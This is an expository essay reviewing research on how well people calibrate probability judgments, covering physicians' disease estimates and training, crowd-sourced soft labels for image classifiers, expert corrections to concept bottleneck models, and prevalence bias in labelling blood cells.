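The median answer was 95%, and at least three quarters of the practitioners said 95% or more. Most of them probably mistook the test's specificity for the answer. They also gave a median of 5% for the chance that someone with a negative result has the disease, but that chance is zero if the test catches every case.

This looks like pure base-rate neglect, but the errors look different in the practitioners' judgments of four patients described in writing: a feverish smoker with a cough, a 45-year-old woman at a routine visit, a 43-year-old woman with unusual chest pain and a normal heart tracing, and a 65-year-old man with smelly urine but no discomfort. For each patient, the practitioners estimated the chance of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one.

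To help show where the errors came from, the last column below gives the estimates a perfect reasoner would have reached by applying the published likelihood ratios to the practitioners' median starting estimate. A likelihood ratio is how much more often a positive result occurs in sick people than in healthy ones, and each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by that ratio.

| Disease and test | Before test: evidence | Before test: median estimate | After positive: evidence | After positive: median estimate | After positive: Bayes' rule from the median starting estimate |
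|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 91% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% | 41–63% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% | 18–23% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% | 69% |

For the mammogram, the median answer of 50% is roughly what Bayes' rule gives someone who starts at 5%, but the true starting probability is about a twentieth of that 5%. The pattern is much the same for pneumonia and urinary infection. Only the stress test led to far too large an increase in the estimated probability. This comparison is rough because medians hide a lot of individual variation. Morgan and colleagues likewise attribute most of the overestimation to the starting estimates.

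So these practitioners' errors came from using the wrong base rates more than from ignoring them. This affects the remedy, because such physicians need the correct prevalence rather than training to take prevalence into account. The result also fits the pneumonia clinic study, in which Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that physicians appeared to use base-rate information correctly even though they overestimated the probability of pneumonia.

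Physicians' wrong estimates may come from the patients they usually see. Morgan and colleagues note that many of their participants worked in training or academic settings, where patients tend to be sicker. Dawson describes an older survey in which surgeons in high-mortality specialties, such as heart surgery, put the death rate for their hospital's whole surgical service at more than double the figure given by surgeons in low-mortality specialties.

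Physicians may also give normal findings too little weight. Suppose a patient starts with a 5% chance of pneumonia, then has one abnormal finding that quadruples the odds and two normal findings that each halve them. The chance should still be 5%, but a physician who counts only the abnormal finding arrives at 17%. *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead) reported that physicians misused normal findings in patients with acute cough, and suggested that it may be harder to reason from the absence of a problem than from its presence. The mammogram answers fit this pattern, since the median estimate was 5% both before the test and after a negative result. But the practitioners adjusted about correctly for a clear chest X-ray, so underweighting normal findings isn't a general failing either.

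The question in the urinary case is also ambiguous. Guidelines now distinguish bacteria in the urine without symptoms from an infection, but older usage did not. A practitioner who counts any bacteria as an infection will give a high probability, and may be right that bacteria are present. The forecasters in Hartford faced the same ambiguity with traces of rain.

A practitioner who overestimates the probability of a disease can still appear underconfident when asked for a diagnosis and how sure they are of it. One who gives the 45-year-old woman a 5% chance of breast cancer has overstated her risk about twentyfold, but is only 95% confident that she is healthy when 99.8% would be justified. Software that corrects for overconfidence by pulling every answer towards 50% would make this estimate worse.

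### Hard cases and steady confidence

How well physicians' confidence in a diagnosis matches their accuracy depends greatly on the difficulty of the case. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) starts from an experiment published in 2013, in which 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases. They got 55.3% of the two easier cases right and 5.8% of the two harder ones. Their confidence averaged 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

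If a rating of 6.4 out of 10 means 64%, these physicians were overconfident by 58 percentage points on the hard cases and 17 on the easier ones. But a rating out of ten is a probability only if it is defined as one, so this conversion may be wrong. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quiz experiments, average confidence varied by 21 points across a similar range of accuracy, compared with eight points here. The internists recorded their confidence several times as they learned the history, examination findings and test results. Those who were more confident requested fewer additional tests, so confidence in a wrong diagnosis could have kept them from discovering the error.

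A cautious critic might say I would be wrong to read much into the size of the gap, because four cases is very few and a case that 94% of internists get wrong is close to a trick question.

 

In a newer experiment with many more cases, *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) gave 52 French general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists 60 short descriptions of patients with headaches. The physicians decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours, and marked their confidence on a line from a random guess (scored as 50%) to certainty (100%). They were right 78.6% of the time and 87.5% confident, and 46 of the 52 were overconfident.

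A gap of nine points is modest, but physicians' confidence again did not track the difficulty of the cases. Official guidelines list warning signs, such as a sudden onset or a stiff neck, that make a headache urgent. Physicians' median accuracy across cases was about 87% when a description contained either no warning sign or at least two, but only 58% when it contained exactly one. Their average confidence did not differ detectably between these groups of cases.

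The physicians were typically four points more confident in their own right answers than in their wrong ones, so a physician's confidence gave some indication of which answers were right. The researchers did not find that more confident physicians were more accurate than less confident ones, so an AI system would have gained nothing here by giving more weight to the more confident physician.

The researchers also asked physicians at the end to estimate their overall accuracy, and report that they underestimated it by about ten points on average. That would match what Gigerenzer and colleagues found with city pairs. However, the paper also gives the median estimate as 83%, which is above the physicians' actual accuracy and so inconsistent with the reported underestimate.

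### Belief or fear of a miss

A physician who gives a 90% probability of pneumonia may not believe it is that likely. Missing a pneumonia can kill the patient, while needless antibiotics usually do less harm, and the estimate may reflect that difference. Dawson uses the term "anticipated regret" for this effect, in which the undesirability of an outcome influences the estimate of its likelihood.

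In principle, a physician can easily separate how likely a disease is from how bad it would be to miss it. Suppose that leaving a pneumonia untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person. If the chance of pneumonia is p, not treating has an expected harm of 9p and treating has an expected harm of 1 − p, so treatment is better whenever p is above 10%. A 20% chance is therefore enough to justify treatment. But if the form has only one box, a physician who believes the chance is 20% may write 90% to mean "treat this as pneumonia". Software that reads the 90% as a probability and then applies its own low threshold for treatment counts the harm of a missed case twice.

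Physicians seem to act on probability thresholds. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski reports that most physicians judging possible pneumonia acted as though the patient had the disease if they thought its probability was above some threshold, and otherwise as though the patient did not. The thresholds varied widely among physicians. Two physicians who assign the same probability may therefore treat a patient differently, so their treatment records would be a poor guide to what they believed.

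Regret probably doesn't explain all of the overestimation. Practitioners still answered 95% to the one-in-1,000 question, which involved no real patient whose disease they could miss. And if fear of a miss were the main cause, one would expect heart attacks to produce some of the worst estimates, but they produced some of the best.

AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* quotes a related objection to Morgan's survey from David Larson, who argued that clinicians may overstate a probability and then "recalibrate that when deciding" on tests or treatment. Larson added that the researchers had not asked about treatment decisions, but they had. After a positive stress test, 78% of practitioners said they would treat for heart disease, though the evidence put the chance at 11% or less. After a clear chest X-ray, 72.5% would still give antibiotics for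 pneumonia. These answers don't show practitioners correcting their estimates when deciding on treatment, although giving antibiotics at a 10–19% chance of pneumonia might be defensible if missing a case would do enough harm. Clinicians may still recalibrate when treating real patients, which a survey cannot measure.

A better form would ask separate questions:

- "Of 100 patients with the same findings as this one, how many would have pneumonia on a chest X-ray today?"
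- "Would you give this patient antibiotics now?"
- "How low would that number have to be before you decided not to?"

The first question specifies the event and the test that defines it. The second lets the physician express her caution separately, and the third reveals her threshold. If the designer uses a proper scoring rule, it should apply only to the first answer.

This may help less than hoped. Morgan and colleagues asked about both probability and treatment, and the probability estimates were still far too high. Asking about 100 patients isn't enough by itself to fix the problem either, as Brenner and colleagues showed with personality predictions.

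### Paper patients

Most of these experiments used written cases. The Brunswik Society (2022), a group that studies judgment in the tradition of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, notes that researchers can give the same written cases to every physician and can repeat a case to see whether a physician answers consistently. They can also vary one symptom at a time, but then the symptoms no longer occur together as they do in life. A physician who has learned that fever and a certain kind of cough go together may find that knowledge useless on cases where the two vary independently.

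Written cases differ from practice in other ways too. The case writer has already noticed the faint breath sounds and decided that they belong in the description, and the physician can't wait a day to see whether the patient improves. The case writer also chooses how common the disease is among the cases. Half of the headaches in the French experiment were urgent, which is unlikely in a general practice, and the physicians did not know the proportion. The set therefore has the same weakness as Oskamp's evenly split profiles.

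Using real patients has different drawbacks. Usually only one physician judges each patient, so a physician may look badly calibrated because of the patients who happened to come in. If only suspicious cases get an X-ray, nobody learns how many of the other patients had pneumonia. The psychologist Tom Stewart pointed out at the Brunswik Society that even a collection of real judgments may not be representative of a physician's experience.

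Physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia both in written cases and in the clinic. Their estimates for heart disease were poor on paper and good in the emergency room, but the paper case was a low-risk woman in primary care, whereas the real patients had come in with chest pain. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the format from the effects of the disease and its frequency. A fair test would give the same physicians real patients and written versions of similar patients, and compare each physician's calibration on the two. Until someone has done that for a given task, good calibration on paper justifies trying a physician's probabilities on real patients, but it is weak evidence that those probabilities are reliable.

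### Teaching physicians to judge their accuracy

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that medical students may learn about test accuracy but get little training in using probabilities with patients. Several groups have tried brief training, all with written cases or images and mostly with beginners.

The simplest method is to show people the correct diagnosis. Kuhn and colleagues randomly assigned 69 first-year residents in general practice to diagnose 12 written cases with or without this feedback. Residents who received it were overconfident by 15 points and the others by 22, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the groups were small, the result is compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of about 17 points, so it is only weak evidence that feedback has no effect.

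The study's other main measure, the absolute gap between confidence and correctness on each case, also showed no significant difference. But that measure rewards exaggeration, like the employer's absolute penalty in the first section. The residents scored 42% on average, so a resident who claimed zero confidence every time would have had an average gap of 0.42, the same as the group without feedback. A resident who honestly said 42% every time would have had a worse average gap, about 0.49.

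A later analysis of the data found that feedback made residents more underconfident on the cases they got right. This does not by itself show poor calibration, because anyone who is less than certain, even if perfectly calibrated, will look underconfident on those cases. It is more worrying that, on a nine-point scale, confidence fell by 0.6 points on correct cases and by only 0.2 on incorrect ones. If that difference is real, feedback made residents' confidence slightly less useful for telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

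An earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration, but its cases were easy. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that participants simply learned to give high ratings, which works when nearly every answer is right. This rule is the opposite of "be less sure", and it would transfer just as badly to patients who are harder to diagnose.

To become better calibrated, people may need to know why they were wrong. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) randomised 125 Dutch interns to three groups, and 116 finished. All the interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another was told whether each diagnosis was right, and the third was given the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to recognise it. The interns then diagnosed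 ten new X-rays without help.

| Feedback received | Correct on new X-rays | Average confidence | Difference | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | +8 points | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 | 0.12 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | −4 | 0.19 |

Staal and colleagues conclude from the rising R² that both kinds of feedback improved calibration. But R² measures how closely confidence and accuracy move together, so it can be perfect even when every probability is 30 points too high. The difference between confidence and accuracy also shrank, mainly because the interns got better at reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points and their confidence by about six. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say whether the interns became better at judging their own accuracy. Oskamp's undergraduates also became better calibrated by getting better at the task.

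Feedback brought no visible gain on difficult X-rays, but the test contained only two of them. The interns also took the test immediately after the training, so it couldn't show whether the gain would last until they saw patients.

Another approach is to have people question their first answer. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, showed 12 pictures of skin conditions to 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. After a quick first diagnosis, 33 students listed the features for and against it, did the same for two alternatives, and then gave a final answer. The other 28 looked for medical terms in a word puzzle instead. At the end, the students who reflected were right 49.7% of the time and the others 38.4%, but about half of that gap existed before the reflection began. The students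 who reflected were overconfident by 15 points and the others by 20, but the difference was not significant.

Reflection did not improve calibration on the harder half of the pictures, where students in both groups were overconfident by more than 35 points. On the easier half, the students who reflected were slightly underconfident and the others slightly overconfident. Listing the evidence against a diagnosis may not help much if the student doesn't know what the right diagnosis looks like. Costa Filho and colleagues similarly suggest that calibration depends on knowledge of the subject. If so, a hospital may get more useful probabilities from its physicians by telling them how common each disease is among their own patients, and by correcting their estimates against known outcomes, than by giving general warnings about overconfidence.

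## Crowd workers putting probabilities on photographs of objects and birds

Psychologists asked physicians for probabilities to study the physicians themselves, whereas machine-learning researchers wanted to use people's uncertainty to train models. At first, the machine-learning researchers collected data on this uncertainty without asking anyone how sure they were.

### Fifty-one clicks per picture

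*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) used the 10,000 test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as cat, frog and truck. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 2,571 people each classified 200 of the pictures for $1.50, clicking one category per picture as quickly and accurately as possible. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, holds about 51 clicks per picture. A picture's soft label is the share of clicks each category received, so if 36 people click "cat" and 15 click "dog", the label is 71% cat and 29% dog.

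The researchers trained eight kinds of network on these soft labels and again on ordinary ones. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures. On pictures unlike the training set, such as zebras that the network should classify as "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Soft labels also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

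Part of this gain may come from corrected labels, a confound that Pavlovic and colleagues designed their digit experiment to avoid. They found that the benefit of relabelling depended on the quality of the old labels, and was close to zero for ordinary handwritten digits. For digits that a computer had blended, people overturned about a third of the computer's labels, and the new majority labels alone added 9 to 15 points of accuracy on the pictures that everyone agreed about. CIFAR-10 is probably closer to the ordinary digits, because its annotators mostly agreed with the original labels. But the gain is only one or two points, so even a few corrected labels could account for some of it.

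The share of annotators who vote for a label is also different from any annotator's confidence in it. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives the example of annotators who all think a picture is 51% likely to be a cat and 49% likely to be a dog. They all click "cat", so the votes don't record their doubt. Votes can also suggest doubt that no annotator had, as when half are certain of "cat", half are certain of "dog", and the label shows 50% for each.

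Counting votes measures disagreement among annotators, so it works even if none of them is calibrated. But it requires many annotators for each image, and few hospitals could have 51 radiologists read every scan.

### Asking six people for probabilities

Collins, Bhatt and Weller therefore asked fewer people for more detailed labels. In their study, 248 crowd workers in the United States labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, mostly ones on which the earlier voters had disagreed. Annotators chose the most likely category and typed a probability for it. They could add a second category with its own probability, and they ticked any categories that the picture definitely did not show. The researchers called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10S.

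| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10S |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10,000 | 1,000, mostly ambiguous |
| People | 2,571 | 248 |
| People per picture | about 51 | about 6 |
| Each person gives | one click | one or two probabilities, and the impossible categories |
| Median time per answer | 1.8 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Total time per picture | about 92 seconds | about 192 seconds |
| Top answer matches the original label | 95% | 84% |

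The newer method needs about an eighth as many annotators per picture but twice as much annotator time. The agreement rates in the last row are not comparable, because CIFAR-10S has harder pictures and its researchers did not exclude people for inaccuracy alone. Annotators were fairly consistent. When they saw a picture a second time, about 7% changed their top category, and the rest changed the probability they gave it by six points on average.

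The meaning of the probabilities is less clear, because the instructions asked annotators to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond. Someone who is sure that a blurry picture shows a frog, but expects many others to see a cat, could honestly answer 95% for their own confidence or 60% for the share of workers they expect to choose frog.

The researchers also had to fill in what annotators left out. If someone gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the remaining 10% could be split equally among the other eight categories, or only among those the annotator had not ruled out. Some annotators put 100% on one or two categories without ruling out all the others. The researchers then moved a small share of the probability to the categories left open, and chose the size of that share by testing which value trained the best networks. This is a crude form of recalibration, since it assumes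 that people who say 100% are less certain than that.

To test the labels, the researchers trained three kinds of network on 7,000 pictures, varying only the labels of 900 of them. They compared the networks' probabilities with CIFAR-10H labels for 3,000 other pictures. Cross-entropy, in the table below, penalises a network for giving a low probability to categories that people chose. Lower is better in both columns.

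| Labels for the 900 pictures | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original single label | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for every category | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| CIFAR-10S probabilities | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Training a network on six people's probabilities worked about as well as training it on 51 people's clicks. But labels with no information about the picture improved calibration as much as the human answers did. Much of the calibration benefit seems to come from no longer training the network to be certain about ambiguous pictures. The human answers did make a difference to cross-entropy, which depends on whether the network assigns probability to the same alternatives as people do.

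The researchers also simulated annotators who named the two most likely categories without giving probabilities, and split the label equally between the two. When networks learned from one annotator's label at a time, these simpler labels gave a cross-entropy of 1.300, compared with 1.281 for the full answers, a difference well within the margin of error. The simpler labels would take an estimated 77 seconds per picture instead of 192, assuming that every part of the answer takes equally long. Collins, Bhatt and Weller conclude that the probabilities provide a useful signal, but a designer on a budget could reasonably decide that naming a second category provides most of it.

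The full answers have a clearer advantage when each picture has only one annotator, as often happens with expensive experts. When tested against CIFAR-10S labels, networks trained on one person's full answer per picture had a calibration error of 0.38, compared with 0.45 for networks trained on one person's click.

These results don't show whether the annotators were calibrated. The researchers judged the probabilities by how well networks trained on them performed, and the equal-probability labels show that a label can improve a network without reflecting anyone's beliefs.

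### Overwriting a feature

When a person corrects a concept-based model, their number directly affects a prediction instead of being one of thousands of training labels. Such a model first estimates features and then computes its answer from them:

features = g(picture), species = f(features)

For a photograph of a bird, g estimates the probabilities of features such as "blue wings" or "forked tail", and f predicts the species from those probabilities.

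When a person overwrites a feature, their number completely replaces the model's estimate. Suppose the model correctly gives "forked tail" a 95% probability, based on a sliver of tail visible behind a branch. A well-calibrated person who can't make out the tail honestly enters 50%, which replaces a better estimate. Calibration alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a correction will help. The person must also have information that the model lacks.

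Probabilities also create a technical problem, because developers usually train f on features that are either 0 or 1, and a value of 0.7 is unlike anything in that training data.

### Doubt from a formula

Collins and colleagues began their study of uncertain corrections with simulated doubt. They built a dataset called UMNIST from handwritten digits. Each example contains ten pictures of zeros and ones, and the model has to count the ones. Each picture supplies one feature, namely whether it shows a one. The researchers chose a noise level δ between 0 and 1 and drew each feature's value at random:

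- between 0 and δ if the digit was a zero
- between 1 − δ and 1 if the digit was a one

They then blended each digit with the opposite digit in the same proportion, so a one with a value of 0.8 became 80% one and 20% zero.

Models trained on features with no uncertainty performed badly when the corrections contained even a little. For example, if δ is 0.4, a feature whose true value is one has an average value of 0.8, so a model that simply adds up ten such features can get a total of eight instead of ten. Training on noisy features made the models more robust, even when the noise level differed between training and testing, but too much noise was harmful.

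The formula simulates a very odd person. With δ at 0.4, she gives at least 60% to every item whose true label is 1 and at most 40% to every item whose true label is 0. She is severely underconfident, because she is always on the right side of 50% but only 80% sure on average. With δ at 0.8, and equal numbers of zeros and ones, her answers between 20% and 80% are no better than chance, but her answers above 80% or below 20% are always right. Models trained with her could learn to trust extreme answers completely, which the quiz results suggest would be a mistake with real people.

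She is also equally unsure about every feature, whereas a real person may be certain of a bird's eye colour and have no idea about its hidden tail. Pavlovic and colleagues cite earlier evidence against the formula's other assumption, that people label blended pictures according to the mixing ratio. In their own experiment with blended digits, they compared a network's confidence with the share of annotators who had been unsure about each picture. For one network, the correlation was −0.72 after training on people's soft labels, so the network was less confident where more annotators had been unsure. After training on the computer's labels, the correlation was −0.10.

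Collins and colleagues repeated the simulation with CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The model used 13 labels, such as whether the lungs showed a lesion, to predict whether the X-ray had no findings. Doubt again made corrections less useful, and training with doubt again helped. The result is limited as evidence about medicine because no clinician stated a probability. Instead, the researchers gave labels marked "uncertain" a value of 0.5 and added noise from the same formula. Only about 5% of the labels were marked this way, and the researchers note that the mark could reflect either human doubt or a problem in extracting the label.

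### How sure is "probably"?

To study real doubt, the researchers used CUB, a popular collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Its original annotators had described 28 kinds of feature, such as wing colour and beak shape, and marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely".

Collins and colleagues tried several numbers for "probably", and the choice sometimes changed the models' accuracy dramatically. Nothing in the data shows which number the annotators would have chosen. A designer who has items with known answers could measure how often "probably" answers are right, although the hard-easy effect suggests the figure would differ on easier or harder pictures.

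Even an accurate probability for the annotator's choice doesn't show which alternatives she had in mind. Suppose she says that a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped, and the researchers take this to mean 70%. She may be hesitating only between "dagger" and "pointed", so "pointed" should get the other 30% and every other shape zero. The researchers call this narrow doubt. They also tried a broad interpretation, which gave the full 30% to each shape she had not chosen. With ten possible shapes, that adds up to 70% + 9 × 30% = 340%. The broad interpretation could make corrections much less useful.

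The models did markedly better when corrections came from labels averaged over a whole species instead of from one annotator's answer about one photograph. Averaging removes individual mistakes, but it also gives every bird of a species the same features. A full set of corrections therefore nearly identifies the species, which is information that nobody judging a single photograph can supply. Group averages are not always better. Peterson and colleagues, who had 51 votes for each picture, found that networks trained on labels for individual pictures matched people's answers more closely than networks trained on an average for each category.

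### Dragging bars for a bird

Collins and colleagues built a tool called UElic so that they wouldn't have to guess what annotators meant. It shows a photograph, a feature such as wing colour, and the possible answers. Annotators tick the answers they find plausible and drag a bar for each one to show its probability. The researchers recruited 89 people from the crowdwork site Prolific, and each described all 28 features of two birds. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 answers. About half of the photographs were ones the models had misclassified.

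Annotators had little at stake, since misjudging a bird's colour harms no one. They earned $9 an hour and a bonus of up to $1 more, which the researchers paid to everyone. Unlike a proper scoring rule, this payment gave them no reason to prefer an honest 70% to a hasty 100%.

Annotators often used the bars to put their doubt on a few specific answers instead of spreading it evenly, which a single word cannot show. However, the calibration curve showed that their probabilities were too extreme. Answers with low probabilities were right more often than the annotators said, and answers with high probabilities were right less often. The researchers suspect that people saved effort by ticking only a few of the plausible answers, which left the others at zero, and by rounding near-certainty up to 100.

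The most common values were 0 and 100. Another peak was at 50, where each bar started. A designer can't tell whether an annotator who left a bar at 50 meant a 50% probability or just didn't move it. A bar with no starting value would avoid this problem.

Most annotators had a fairly low expected calibration error, and a few had a very high one. The researchers point out that the many correct zeros for rare answers, such as "purple", make these figures look better than they should. Easy questions had the same effect on the annotator's score in the first section. Each person also described only two birds, so one misleading photograph could affect half of their answers. The spread is therefore a poor basis for ranking individuals, but it is a reason not to apply one correction to everyone. People who described the same bird also disagreed considerably, especially about the shape and pattern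 of its wings.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because annotators interpreted the question differently. The bars for a feature did not have to add up to 100, and a significant number of annotators went well over. A total above 100 makes sense if the question is which colours appear on a black and white wing, but not if it is which single colour describes the wing best. The forecasters in Hartford may have had the same problem, since they had not settled whether a trace of rain counted.

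The answer key may also have made the annotators look more extreme than they were. The researchers scored each answer against the original CUB labels, averaged over all birds of the same species. Suppose an annotator describes every photograph perfectly and always says 0% or 100%, but the species average is wrong for one photograph in ten, perhaps because a young bird lacks the adult's markings. Her 100% answers will seem to be right only 90% of the time, and some features she rated 0% will seem to be present. The researchers found this same pattern of over-extremity. They acknowledge that the averages are not definitive, but they also checked answers by hand and found mistakes. The annotators were probably too extreme, but the study cannot show by how much.

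### When real doubt made the model worse

The researchers then used the CUB-S answers to correct their models. In some tests they chose at random which features to correct. In others they used Skyline, a best-case procedure that is given the true species and the person's answers in advance, and at each step corrects the feature that will help most.

Under Skyline, the first few corrections improved accuracy quickly, but the last ones lowered it because some corrections changed a right prediction into a wrong one. For example, Skyline tended to leave the colour of the bird's upper parts until the end, so correcting that feature usually helped less than correcting others or did harm. No real system could use Skyline, because it requires knowing the species in advance, but it shows that even ideal choices could not make every correction useful.

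Training with doubt had worked in the simulations but only partly worked here. The researchers trained models on the old bird labels with various numbers for "probably". These models lost less accuracy than models trained on features marked as certain, but they still struggled with the CUB-S answers. This result tests the digit formula only indirectly, because the bird models had never seen its noise. Their training had a similar flaw, though, since a researcher had picked one number and applied it to every "probably". Real annotators seem to have left the tool's default in place, rounded to 0 and 100, and used the bars differently for different features, which models trained on such regular doubt had no way to learn.

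The models also received only part of the annotators' answers. CUB has 311 possible feature values, but researchers usually keep only 112 to avoid those with very few labels. The CUB-S annotators put substantial probability on values that this filter removes. If someone gives 60% to a colour that the filter removes and 40% to one that it keeps, the model receives only the 40%.

The workers' probabilities for eye colour nearly always added up to about 100%, whereas the totals for upper-part colour varied much more. The researchers take this as a sign that eye colour is easier to describe. A designer might therefore get more from choosing the right questions than from asking for probabilities on every feature. A short trial could show which features people judge well before anyone feeds their answers into a model.

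Experts might do better than these annotators. An ornithologist can infer what a hidden tail looks like from the rest of the bird, and will know the colour "buff", which the crowd workers rarely chose even when it was appropriate. But an ornithologist who recognises the species may fill in features that the photograph doesn't show. Her answers would then match the species averages very well without showing that she can judge what is in the picture.

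### Corrections since 2025

Most later work has moved the uncertainty from the person to the model. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), a paper on conveying the uncertainty of evidence to AI models, reviews this work and concludes that recent methods use uncertainty to represent, train, select, evaluate or repair the layer of features. One reason for the shift, according to *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is that expert feature labels are expensive. That paper's method gets the labels from language models and estimates how uncertain they are.

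*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports an experiment that simulated human error by giving models deliberately wrong corrections. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few mistakes, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more. Wrong corrections may therefore do more damage in a project with unreliable annotators, because the same kind of people may both label the training data and correct the finished model.

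In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) penalized a model during training each time it deferred to a person, so that it learned to defer only when the person was more likely to be right. For the bird photographs, they simulated people's answers about features by sampling from the old certainty labels, following Collins and colleagues, and assumed that people always identified the species correctly. Allowing the model to defer on features as well as species then brought no advantage. This supports the point about the hidden tail, since deferring helps only if the person's answer is more accurate than the model's.

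A person could also flag a feature as unreliable without supplying a new value. This would suit someone who can tell that the model's prediction about a bird's tail is unreliable but can't see the tail to correct it. *ReCBM* (2026) simulates this. The researchers made some of the model's confident feature predictions wrong and some of its doubtful ones right. They then corrected only the uncertainty of these predictions, marking wrong ones as unreliable and right ones as reliable. Both the features and the final answers became more accurate, on bird photographs and on two other datasets. But the simulated helper always knew which predictions were wrong, so the result is a best case. A real person's flags would help only as far as they separated right predictions from wrong ones.

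One of these later studies, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), recruited 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each judged ten photographs of either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model suggested whether the growth was malignant and displayed features such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider from 0 to 1. Seven of the 12 moved the sliders, 93 times in total.

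Their corrections mostly made the features more accurate but did not generally improve the model's diagnosis. Only 14 of the 93 corrections changed it at all. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model and the doctors relied on different features. If so, even a perfectly calibrated correction can have little effect on the diagnosis, because the model gives little weight to the feature the doctor knows about.

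The researchers also had 104 lay people play blackjack with advice from a similar model. People's corrections tended to make the advice worse when the model read the cards almost perfectly, but left it as good as before or improved it when the model misread some cards. Some of the harm came from players moving sliders to see what would happen.

The same habit makes it impossible to measure the dermatologists' calibration. A slider at 0.7 could mean that the doctor was 70% sure of a feature, or that she wanted to see how the diagnosis would change. Furby and colleagues counted both kinds of adjustment in one category, which accounted for 45 of the 93 adjustments. None of these later studies asked experts for the probability of a feature and checked the answers against a reference standard. Doing so with dermatologists would require a separate control for trying out values, so that the number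 a doctor submits reflects only what she believes.

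## Annotators looking for cancerous blood cells

A blast is an immature white blood cell, and an unusual number of them in a blood sample can indicate leukaemia. Psychologists at Vanderbilt University and their collaborators showed photographs of single white blood cells to students, crowd workers and hospital laboratory staff, and asked whether each cell was a blast. They later took the task to a commercial platform where people label medical images for prizes. Most cells in such work are normal, which strongly affects how people answer.

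### Rare cells and majority votes

*Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021) reported two experiments with students. The researchers varied how often blasts appeared and told the students the proportion before each block of cells. In one experiment, 39 students worked through 21 blocks of 48 cells, with 25%, 50% or 75% blasts. In the other, 57 students judged two blocks of 80 cells with 50% blasts, then 12 blocks with either 10% or 90%. All the students had practised with feedback but received none during the test.

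When blasts were rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and mistook normal cells for blasts less often. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed these data to see whether majority votes would reduce errors. For each cell they drew seven students' answers at random and took the majority, repeating this 100 times. Voting reduced both kinds of error in most conditions. But it increased misses at 10% blasts and false alarms at 90%, where the average student was already wrong more than half the time.

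A crowd of three shows why. Suppose each student recognises a blast with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three recognise it or if exactly two do:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, a majority of three recognises 78.4% of the blasts. If p is 0.489, as it was for the average student at 10% blasts, the majority recognises 0.117 + 0.367 = 48.4%, so misses rise from 51.1% to 51.6%. With seven students they rise to 52.4%. The break-even point is p = 0.5, and additional votes move the result further from 50% in whichever direction p already lies. In this example, the platform would have paid for seven answers and got slightly worse labels than from one.

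The students may not have been reasoning badly. When blasts are rare, a cell of the same appearance is less likely to be one, so someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should say "non-blast" more often, and will miss more blasts as a result. But missing a leukaemia is much worse than taking a second look at a normal cell. If annotators give a probability instead of a yes/no answer, the hospital can account for that difference separately, as with the physicians' pneumonia estimates.

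Nineteen laboratory professionals also took part, judging cells of which 50% and then 90% were blasts. Trueblood (2022) reports in *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making* that they too raised more false alarms when blasts were common, though they were about 90% accurate, compared with about 70% for the students. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence from a cell until it is strong enough for one of the two answers. In this model, the students' bias came more from leaning towards the more common answer before looking, while the professionals' came more from how they evaluated the cell itself.

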